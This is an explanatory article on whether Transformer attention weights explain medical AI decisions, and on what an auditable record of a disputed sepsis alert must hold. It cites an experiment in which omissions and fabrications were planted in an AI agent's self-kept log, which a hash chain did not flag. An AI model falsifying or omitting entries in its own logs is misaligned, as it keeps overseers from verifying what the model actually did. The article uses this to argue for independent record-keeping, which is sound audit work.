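# Attention weights and the auditing of Transformer decisions in medicine

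## Transformers in medicine and the attention weights they compute

A Transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of inputs, such as the words of a sentence, into a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It now underlies most large language models, and researchers and hospitals use it to predict illness, read scans and summarise patient records. A Transformer computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of one input's information goes into the network's representation of another. Developers often display these weights as a heat map over the input, with the most heavily weighted words or diagnoses in the strongest colour, as though the map showed why the model gave its answer. Whether it does matters in medicine because a doctor may act on the answer, and an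 investigator may later have to establish why it was wrong.

### From tokens to a score

A Transformer takes its input as tokens. In text a token is a word or part of one, in an image it is a small patch, and in a patient record it can be a coded event such as a diagnosis. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025), for example, introduces Delphi-2M, a small medical Transformer that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its vocabulary has 1,258 tokens: 1,256 diagnoses, death, and a "no event" token that fills long healthy stretches. The model also takes sex, body mass, smoking and drinking as inputs, but does not predict them.

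The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. Delphi-2M uses 120 numbers per token; the 2017 Transformer used 512. The network then adds a second vector that encodes position, so that the order of the sequence can affect the result. Position means the place in the sentence for text and the patient's age at the time of the event for Delphi-2M.

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in Delphi-2M. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this passage as a residual stream. Each token has a running vector, and each component of a layer takes the current vectors as input, computes an update and adds it to the stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in the standard design, the stream is therefore the only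 channel through which components in different layers or at different positions can affect one another.

Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens using several attention heads in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the 2017 model, the feed-forward block multiplied each token's 512 numbers by a learned matrix to get 2,048, set the negative ones to zero, and multiplied the result by a second matrix to get back to 512. Ferrando and colleagues report one interpretation of this block as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in a token's vector and the second supplies the content to add when a pattern is present.

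After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A language model uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again. Delphi-2M's scores give daily rates of disease, while other medical models output a single probability, such as the chance of septic shock within a day. Because each component adds its output to the vector, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final score as a sum of one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the starting vector.

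In most text models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this "decoder-only" design as standard in GPT, Gemini and Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. An outside auditor of a medical product that runs on those models therefore cannot be sure of even their basic layout.

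### The attention formula

Each attention head computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Q, K and V are tables that stack these vectors, one row per token. The superscript T turns the rows of K into columns, so QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of a given length, it is largest when they point the same way. In the formula, d is the number of entries in a key, which is 64 in the 2017 model. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each number in a row and divides each result by the row's total. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 in each row. Multiplying them by V gives each token a weighted average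 of the values, which the head multiplies by another learned matrix and adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a record has three tokens, diabetes, kidney disease and a fracture, and the fracture's query, after division by √d, scores 2 against the diabetes key, 1 against the kidney disease key and 0 against its own. Softmax converts these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The diabetes value is then multiplied by 0.67 in the mixture, regardless of its size.

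The division by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make softmax hardly respond to small adjustments, which stalls learning. The head can also easily hide later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of 0.

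A single head produces a single average, which blurs different kinds of information. Vaswani and colleagues therefore gave each attention block eight heads with separate matrices. Delphi-2M has 12 heads per layer and 144 in total. For a patient with 50 tokens, each head computes up to 1,275 weights, so one pass through the network produces up to about 180,000. A heat map shows the weights from one head or an average across many.

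### How the weights came to look like an explanation

Attention predates the Transformer and was invented to improve machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word and had the network compute a new weighted average of these vectors for each word it produced. In their English-to-French test, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.8 to 26.8 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

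Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights, with the English words along one side and the French along the other. For "European Economic Area", the bright squares ran in reverse order, pairing "zone" with "Area" first, because French reverses the word order. They took such plots to show which source words were more important for each output word. Three years later, Vaswani and colleagues, whose Transformer dropped the older word-by-word machinery and relied on attention throughout, mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit". But *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with the output of a conventional word-alignment program and warned that the two need not agree.

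An attention weight describes one mixing step inside the network and does not measure what influenced the output. Heat maps of the weights are appealing because the weights look like shares of the credit, since they are positive, add up to 1, and each belong to a word or diagnosis that a person can read. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a film review that a model classed as negative, with a heavy weight on the word "waste". The paper disputes the inference that "waste" therefore decided the classification, and it set off a long argument about the question.

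### Medical uses

Models of patient records treat a medical history much as a language model treats text. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which the records company Epic Systems developed with Microsoft and Yale and trained on the histories of 118 million patients. Comet predicts the next event in a history, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a laboratory result or the passage of time. To estimate a risk, it generates many possible futures for the patient and counts how often the event occurs. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models built for each task, though not in predicting complications for patients with high cholesterol. Each risk estimate involves many sets of attention weights, because Comet computes a separate set at every step of every simulated future.

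Training such models raises problems that training on text does not. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* that developers typically join all patients' histories into one long stream, so the model can draw on one patient's record when it processes another's. Their best alternative raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by a relative 9.3%.

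Images need an extra step to become tokens. *CODA* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an image encoder turns the scan into vectors and a further step maps these into the same space as the text tokens. The scan, the patient's record and the doctor's question then form one sequence. *HounsWorld* (2026) presents a current model for reading three-dimensional CT scans, also called HounsWorld, with 3 billion parameters. The model answers clinical questions, drafts reports and can clean up noisy low-dose scans.

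Language models now also summarise and advise within the record system itself. Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, reported that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with an Epic product that uses AI to pull insights from patient records for office visits. Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties*, covered an AI product for clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations. The product adds specialist guidance and 22 medical calculators to the screens clinicians normally use.

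### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes what caused the model's output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation of it. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction and can't tell this from the explanation.

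Testing whether an explanation helps its users does not show whether it describes the model faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The maps would help people make better decisions, because the kind of text highlighted would indicate whether the answer was correct, but none would show how the model reached that answer. Asking people to rate the explanations also fails, because anyone who could recognise a faithful one would already understand the model.

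Jacovi and Goldberg would treat a heat map as a claim to test, for instance by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. They also identify, without endorsing it, an assumption behind such maps that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. There is good reason to doubt this assumption in medicine, where the meaning of a raised creatinine level depends on whether the patient has long-standing kidney disease or had a normal result yesterday.

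An explanation simplifies the calculation it describes, so it is unlikely to pass every test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers still have no direct way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model.

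A warning system for emergency departments shows how the two properties can be confused in practice. In *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) used 48 hours of vital signs and blood results, in quarter-hour steps, to predict septic shock, cardiac arrest and three other events within the next day. They write in the introduction that attention weights let clinicians see the factors that influence a decision, but the display they built into the hospital's record system uses Grad-CAM, a technique from image networks that works from gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes). The top-ranked features varied from patient to patient, which Chang and colleagues took as a sign that the model adapts to individual cases, but an unfaithful display could also vary in that way.

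### One decision or the whole model

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, distinguish local explanations, which concern one output for one input, from global explanations, which describe how a model works overall. Delphi-2M has been explained in both ways. For one participant, Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP, a method that compares predictions made from different subsets of the inputs, and found that a run of digestive diagnoses had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. They obtained a global explanation by averaging SHAP scores over 100,639 people. The model's attention maps provided another, showing that cancer diagnoses kept receiving weight for long periods while the weight on septicaemia faded quickly.

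The global view also revealed a flaw in Delphi-2M, which predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital data on file as for people without it, partly because the study's hospital records were missing for some participants. An explanation that reported this influence would describe the model accurately but mislead readers about the patient. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the model's dependencies as causes of disease.

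### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Before approval, a regulator has no individual decision to explain. Whatever the law requires manufacturers to disclose, the regulator needs to know how the model behaves across the patients it will serve, so global evidence is more useful. For example, a regulator would want to find the hospital-data flaw in Delphi-2M and to know how the model performs in another country. Its average AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 on Danish records and 0.69 in the comparable British test.

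A clinician at the bedside has little time to decide whether to act on a model's output for one patient. Zhao and colleagues think explanations for such users should build appropriate trust without requiring technical expertise. As the punctuation example shows, an unfaithful display can help for a while if it happens to look better when the model is right, but the clinician cannot tell from the display when this stops being true.

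An incident investigator examines a single decision after harm has occurred, with more time and stricter requirements for an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists assigning blame and persuading people among the purposes of explanation, and an investigator who has to assign blame cannot work with an explanation made to persuade. Suppose that the emergency-department score missed a case of septic shock, and that a heat map highlights lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. Chang and colleagues scaled each measurement from 0 to 1 and filled gaps with 0, so the model receives a 0 both when the lactate result is missing and when it is the lowest on the scale. To find out which case applied, the investigator needs the original patient record as it stood when the score was calculated.

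## What an auditable record of one decision must contain

An investigator may need to know what happened, such as whether a lactate result was low or missing, and why the model then scored the patient as it did. A full answer to one question can leave the other open. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) uses "traceability" for whether people can reconstruct how a system used its data and "explainability" for whether they can interpret its decisions. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "traceability" for linking a language model's output back to its training data. Such links are hard to recover because training turns the data into parameters that do not point back to their sources.

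Audit-grade traceability means having both a decision record that someone can replay and an explanation whose faithfulness someone has tested. A hospital with a perfect log of its alerts may still not know why its model raised them, and it cannot apply even a well-tested explanation method to a past alert if nobody kept the input. Audit-grade traceability is not a legal term, and no regulator appears to have adopted the combination as a standard.

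### A disputed sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital runs a Transformer that reads each ward patient's record every 15 minutes and estimates the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next day. It alerts staff when the estimate reaches 0.60. At 02:14 it gives a 71-year-old man with heart failure a score of 0.80, and the screen highlights his temperature, heart rate and white cell count. The doctor on duty gives him antibiotics and two litres of fluid. By morning he has fluid in his lungs and needs intensive care, and his blood cultures later show no infection. His family complains, and the hospital appoints an investigator, who would want to know:

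- Which measurements, orders and notes did the model receive at 02:14, and which were missing, late or wrong?
- Which version of the model produced the 0.80, and does it give 0.80 again on the same input?
- What did the doctor see, at what time, and what did the doctor do about it?
- Has anyone altered the record since?
- Which entries raised the score, and would the alert have appeared without them?

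Only the question about which entries raised the score concerns why the model produced it. The investigator can't make much progress on that question without answers to the others, because testing an explanation means running the same model again on edited copies of the same input.

### What to store

The central item is the input exactly as the model received it, after all preprocessing. The patient's chart cannot replace it, because staff correct entries, laboratories post results late, and conversion software fills gaps and rescales numbers before the data reaches the model. Some of those steps lose information, as happened with the missing lactate result, so the hospital should also keep the raw values.

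*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed layout for such a record. The software it describes checks actions proposed by a language model, such as sending a patient's papers to a nursing facility, before they are carried out. Its sample record holds pointers to where the patient data are stored and a time-stamped hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change. One pointer is a request for the patient's most recent creatinine result, so it returns a different number after the next blood test. The hash would show that the data had changed, but the old value could not be recovered from it. ClinGuard runs its checks on a frozen snapshot of the data, and to replay a decision, a hospital would have to keep that snapshot for as long as a dispute could arise.

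The record must also identify the model and the software around it. A hash of the parameter file is more reliable than a label such as "version 3", because it changes whenever the parameters do, while a label depends on the person who assigns it. The preprocessing code, the numerical libraries and the alert threshold need versions too. ClinGuard stores a hash of the software package that checked each action, so an auditor can repeat the check with the same build. The record must also include run-time settings, namely any random seed, the number format, the type and number of graphics chips, and how many requests the server was handling together.

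If a language model contributes to the decision, the record must contain the whole prompt, including instructions that the user never sees. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with modified hidden instructions, after bad updates or actions by rogue employees. A log of users' questions alone would not have shown the cause. The record must also identify the version of each retrieved document, since a hospital may revise a sepsis guideline between the alert and the inquiry. ClinGuard records the source, version and retrieval time of each piece of evidence.

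The record should contain the unrounded output, the explanation shown on the screen, and the method that produced the explanation. It also needs more than one time stamp. ClinGuard's sample record shows a discharge order at 14:02:11, a data snapshot at 14:02:45, evidence retrieved at 14:02:50 and 14:03:02, and a log entry at 14:03:10. In the sepsis case, a white cell count from blood drawn at 01:30 might not reach the chart until 02:20. Anyone reading the chart a month later would assume that the model had the count, even if it ran before 02:20.

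Finally, the record should show what the clinician saw and did, and when. ClinGuard lists the sign-offs an action requires, by role, status and time, and the alternatives it rejected, with reason codes. If the doctor ordered the antibiotics at 02:05, before the alert, the alert did not cause the order. Without the time of the order, the investigator cannot tell whether the doctor had already decided or was showing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

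### Why a replay can fail

A replay runs the same model version on the same stored input to reproduce an earlier output. One obstacle is deliberate randomness. Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Models that simulate many futures for a patient, as Comet does, also draw at random, so their records must include the random number generator's seed. The sepsis model computes a single score without any random draws, so its replay should match exactly, but it may not.

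Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A Transformer performs long additions in every layer, and graphics chips split them up in whatever way is fastest for the number of requests being processed. A patient's score can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was.

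To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With replacement routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate test on a smaller model, these routines lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang, a program for serving language models, now offers a similar deterministic mode. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal operation and only one in the deterministic mode.

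Making one answer repeatable can slow every request on a shared server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, and total output dropped from 931 to 415 tokens a second when one of them needed a repeatable answer. Their alternative generates tokens in the ordinary fast way, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups with a fixed order of addition. Where the two versions disagree, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The check runs only on requests selected for it, so a hospital could use it for clinical alerts but not for drafting letters.

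Hardware and number format can also change a model's output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. In the study's worst case, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On a broader mathematics test, the same model varied by about 1 point. Both figures come from a 16-bit number format, and with 32-bit arithmetic they fell to 0 and 0.12.

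*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two common 16-bit formats on the same hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the test. Du and colleagues warn that an auditor's copy of a model may therefore fail to reproduce the logged output. Different text can still give the same result. When one of the models wrote computer programs, only 26.2% matched token for token, but 97.6% agreed on whether the program worked. But on school mathematics problems, the same model's final answer switched between right and wrong in 19% of cases. A partial remedy is to repeat the last calculation in 32 bits whenever the two leading tokens are almost tied. On one type of chip, this raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points and took less than 4% more time, but it stopped helping once the server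 handled eight or more requests together.

Most of these experiments concern long texts, in which one changed token alters everything after it. A risk score has no such cascade, so what matters is how far the number itself moves. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies variation in token probabilities as well as in the finished text. Yuan and colleagues show two runs with identical text up to a point where the probability of "know" as the next word was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in the other. If a hospital read its sepsis score off a language model's probabilities, a shift of three points would not affect an alert at 0.80, but it could create or cancel one at 0.61. The hospital should replay a sample of alerts under different server loads, measure the spread, and set a tolerance before any dispute arises.

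### When the vendor changes the model

A decision cannot be replayed if the model that made it is no longer available. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A hospital that had logged only that name could not have replayed its earlier decisions, even with temperature 0 and a fixed seed.

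The findings are based on one rater's scoring of what companies disclose, which a co-author then audited. They do not measure how carefully the companies keep their own archives, but an outside investigator has only the disclosures to work with. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that host other developers' models, and only Together AI stated the number format, the setting that changed many outputs in the experiments of Du and colleagues. Another host, Replicate, identifies each model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an investigator can confirm that today's copy is bit for bit the same as the one that ran before.

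Customers can also watch for changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 commercial access points every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose parameters are public, which customers might have expected to stay fixed. Of the providers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives and applies it to 131 access points. A hospital can learn from such monitoring that its sepsis model may have changed in May, but it can't recover the April version unless it has its own copy of the parameters or a contract that obliges the vendor to keep one.

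### What hashes and signatures can prove

The family may suspect that someone edited the record after the complaint. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes the 02:14 score from 0.80 to 0.55, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. ClinGuard also signs each entry with a cryptographic key to show which component wrote it. Wu and colleagues checked a chain of 100,000 entries in about two-thirds of a second.

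An administrator with full access can defeat a hash chain that has no other safeguards by deleting its latest entries, or by replacing both the log and the tools that verify it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to publish the newest hash to an outside witness at intervals, keep the log on storage that cannot be overwritten, and give oversight staff their own read-only copy. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that an entry's size can also reveal information, since a larger record may correspond to a scan or a long clinical note, and proposes evidence entries of one fixed size.

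A hash chain cannot detect events that were never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications in the log of an AI agent. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Leaving an event out changes neither the remaining entries nor their signatures. If a vendor claims that the system raised no earlier alert that night, a signed alert from 23:40 would refute the claim, but a valid log without one would not confirm it. Confirming it requires records outside the vendor's control, such as the paging system's. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the relevant article does not name the records or record-keepers that would settle a claim.

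Nor does a hash say anything about truth. If a nurse typed a temperature of 39.8 instead of 36.8, the hash protects the error.

### Testing the explanation

With a replayable record, the investigator can test the three highlighted entries. The usual approach is a deletion test, which removes the inputs that an explanation names and measures how far the output moves. It has two standard measures. Write f(x) for the model's score on the full input x, and r for the entries that the explanation names. Then

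Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A large comprehensiveness means the score depended on the named entries. A sufficiency close to 0 means those entries alone nearly reproduce the score, so a lower value is better, despite the measure's name.

The investigator removes the three highlighted entries (temperature, heart rate and white cell count), and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.05, and the alert would still have gone off. The investigator then restores them and removes another doctor's 01:50 orders for blood cultures and a lactate test, which the screen did not highlight. The score falls to 0.30, well below the threshold. Keeping only the three highlighted entries gives, say, 0.35, for a sufficiency of 0.45. By both measures, the display explained the alert poorly. This bears on the complaint because the display misled the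 doctor into taking the alert as independent evidence of infection, when the score largely reflected a colleague's suspicion.

Several things could make this inference wrong. If replays of the same input differ by 0.03, a fall of 0.05 is close to noise, though a fall of 0.50 is not. Larger sets of entries tend to move the score more, so the investigator should compare sets of similar size and include some chosen at random. Overlapping information is harder to deal with. A nurse's observation score elsewhere in the chart may already reflect the man's temperature and heart rate, so removing both entries might barely change the model's score even if the model had used them.

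The result of a deletion test also depends on how the data are removed. A ward patient with no recorded heart rate is unusual, so the model may respond to the gap itself. Substituting the man's readings from the day before avoids the gap, but the test then shows what the score would have been if nothing had changed overnight, which is slightly different from removing the data. An auditor should try more than one substitute and report each result. If the results disagree, the test has not established what drove the alert.

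Faithfulness is the main test of an explanation, but it should pass others. One is completeness, meaning that the explanation accounts for the whole score. A note that the man's temperature raised his score by 0.05 might be correct and still leave out the two orders that mattered most. Attribution methods assign each input a number for its contribution, and some require these numbers to add up to the difference between the patient's score and that of a reference patient. If the reference patient scores 0.10, the contributions to the man's score must add up to the remaining 0.70. A method can credit the wrong entries even when its numbers add up correctly, so this check cannot replace a deletion test.

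An explanation is stable across retraining if it stays the same when developers train the model again on the same data from a different random start. Suppose the new model also gives the man a score of 0.80, but its explanation lists different entries. Both explanations may be faithful, since two networks can compute the same score in different ways. The investigator cares only about the version that ran at 02:14, so stability matters more to the hospital, which should not tell staff that "the model looks at white cell counts" if that is true of only one training run in three.

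An explanation should also change when the model changes. Developers can test this by replacing the model's learned parameters with random numbers, which erases what it learned. If the display still highlights temperature, heart rate and white cell count, it reflects the input or the display software rather than the model. A less drastic test is to retrain the model without access to test orders. If the explanation still includes those orders, it is wrong.

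### What published designs record

No published design examined here covers both halves of the sepsis inquiry. ClinGuard comes closest to providing the record. For its reasons, it stores the results of its own rule checks, such as a missing required form, but not how the language model arrived at its proposal. Its log entry identifies the exact build of the checking software but has no field for the language model's random seed or number format. ClinGuard is a proof of concept that Wu and colleagues tested on past and synthetic patient data, not in live care.

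The AI Model Passport documents a model's development. Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Passport*, describe it as a digital identity for models. They tried it on software that outlines prostate lesions in MRI scans, within a European project holding data from more than 14,300 patients. The passport records who collected and anonymised the data, who marked up the images and their years of experience, each preprocessing step with its software version, the training settings and the final test results. To limit storage, it covers only the model the developers select, not every training run. Developers enter the intended purpose and known risks by hand.

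For the sepsis inquiry, a passport would confirm which model the hospital had installed and might reveal how its developers had filled gaps in the training data. It would contain nothing about what happened at 02:14, because Kalokyri and colleagues had not yet connected it to any monitoring of models in use. The passport identifies files by MD5, a hash function that catches accidental changes well. MD5 offers weak protection against a deliberate swap, because cryptographers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 code.

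FG-Trac, Chen and colleagues' system, tracks individual training examples. It gives each person a coded identifier, logs when training used that person's record, and estimates whether the record pushed the model towards or away from the right answer for someone else. To make this estimate, it compares the two people's gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to correct the model on each person, at several saved stages of training. If the directions agree, the record helped. FG-Trac then combines the hashes of all log entries into one hash and places it on a blockchain, where the developer cannot replace it unnoticed. On two sets of brain scans, from 871 and 582 people, accuracy barely changed, but each pass through the training data took two to three times as long.

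FG-Trac writes no logs during prediction, so prediction took no longer than before. The investigator could use it to check whether a particular patient's record had helped to train the sepsis model, but not to find out what input the model received that night. Chen and colleagues also do not address operators who deliberately switch logging off.

For one participant in a study of attention deficit disorder, FG-Trac's log reports that the model divided its attention 0.53 to 0.47 between the brain scan and personal data. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that both contributed meaningfully. The blockchain can show that nobody has altered these figures, but finding out whether the diagnosis would have changed without the scan would require a deletion test, which they do not report.

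## What an attention weight leaves out of the computation

After computing an attention weight, a Transformer does a lot more arithmetic before it produces an output, and each step can change how much a token matters. Chen and colleagues nevertheless read attention weights as contributions to a diagnosis, assuming that a weight measures influence.

### The value that a weight multiplies

Suppose a very simple sepsis model has one attention head, whose output goes straight into the alert score. The score here is the raw number before conversion to a probability, so it can be negative. The head looks at three tokens:

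| Token | Weight | Effect of its value on the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Normal lactate result | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.40 |
| Order for blood cultures | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to −0.03. A heat map of the weights would show the temperature in the strongest colour, although it contributes least. The lactate result would come second, and the doctor could not see from the map that it lowered the score.

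In a real model the values are vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight on token j, xⱼ is that token's current vector, and f(xⱼ) is its value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The weights alone leave out f(xⱼ), so Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of the whole product, αᵢⱼf(xⱼ).

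Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of f(x) typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, so the correction is modest for many tokens. It is much larger for the separator marker that BERT's input format places after each paragraph. Earlier researchers had noticed that this marker gets very heavy weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the heavier its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the marker added little to the output. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones. A map of the weights would not show this, because the weights had almost no relation to word frequency.

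Vector lengths also matched words more accurately than attention weights in a German-to-English translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues used each measure to guess which German word corresponded to each English word, then compared the guesses with a hand-made answer key. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths.

A vector's length leaves out its direction. Ranking the three sepsis tokens by length would put them in the correct order, but it would not show that the lactate result's contribution is negative. If the final score depends on only one direction in the vector space, a long vector at right angles to that direction has no immediate effect on the score, though a later layer may still use it.

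### Paths around the head

Because the network adds a head's output to the residual stream, a token's updated vector can consist mostly of its own earlier content. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of each updated vector in BERT came from other tokens. The average was 97.1% based on attention weights alone, and 85.2% when they also considered the lengths of the value vectors. It fell to 22.3% when they included the token's own vector in the residual stream, and to 18.8% when they also included layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread.

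The last figure probably doesn't carry over to models that predict a patient's next event. Most of BERT's input words are not hidden, and for those it mainly has to reproduce the word it was given. At the hidden positions, where it has to predict the missing word, Kobayashi and colleagues found relatively more mixing in the middle and later layers. A model that forecasts illness from the last token of a record must also gather information at that token's position. The general point still applies, since no attention weight includes the residual path.

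A token's vector already contains information from other tokens when it reaches the feed-forward block, which can strengthen some of that information and suppress the rest. Suppose one unit in the block adds a fever signal of 0.8 to a test-order signal of 0.6, subtracts a threshold of 1, and sets negative results to zero. The two signals together produce 0.4, but either one alone produces zero. Attention weights give each token a separate share, so they cannot show that this output requires both signals.

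Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a layer's parameters in typical models, according to Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. The researchers computed how much each token contributed to each vector before and after the feed-forward step, then compared the two rankings. On a scale where 0 means an unchanged order, the average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some layers changed the order much more than others. The residual path and normalisation then cancelled part of the effect, so in most layers the token contributions changed but stayed broadly similar.

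### Tokens that no longer stand for themselves

A heat map labels each attention weight with a word or diagnosis. That label is accurate at the first layer, where each vector still represents a single token. In later layers, the vector in the "temperature" position also contains information added by earlier layers, which might include information about the order for blood cultures. A large weight on "temperature" in layer 8 could therefore bring in information about that order.

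Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each vector was to small changes in every input token. After the first layer, the token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity. Its share fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that only about a fifth of each update comes from other tokens, because the two measures treat small influences differently. Brunner and colleagues add up the sensitivities to all the other tokens, so dozens of slight influences make a large total. Kobayashi and colleagues first combine the other tokens' contributions into one vector and then measure its length, so opposing contributions can cancel.

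Mixing does not erase a token's identity. Using a simple learned transformation, Brunner and colleagues could still match 93% of the vectors in the last layer to the right input token, and the original token was the largest single contributor in about 70% of cases. The labels on a heat map are therefore usually right about where a vector started, but they show little of the information mixed into it since. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) point out in *Order in the Court* that studies of individual heads tend to assume the link between vector and token. Some methods, such as attention rollout, try to track the mixing by combining the weights of successive layers.

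### Heads that disagree

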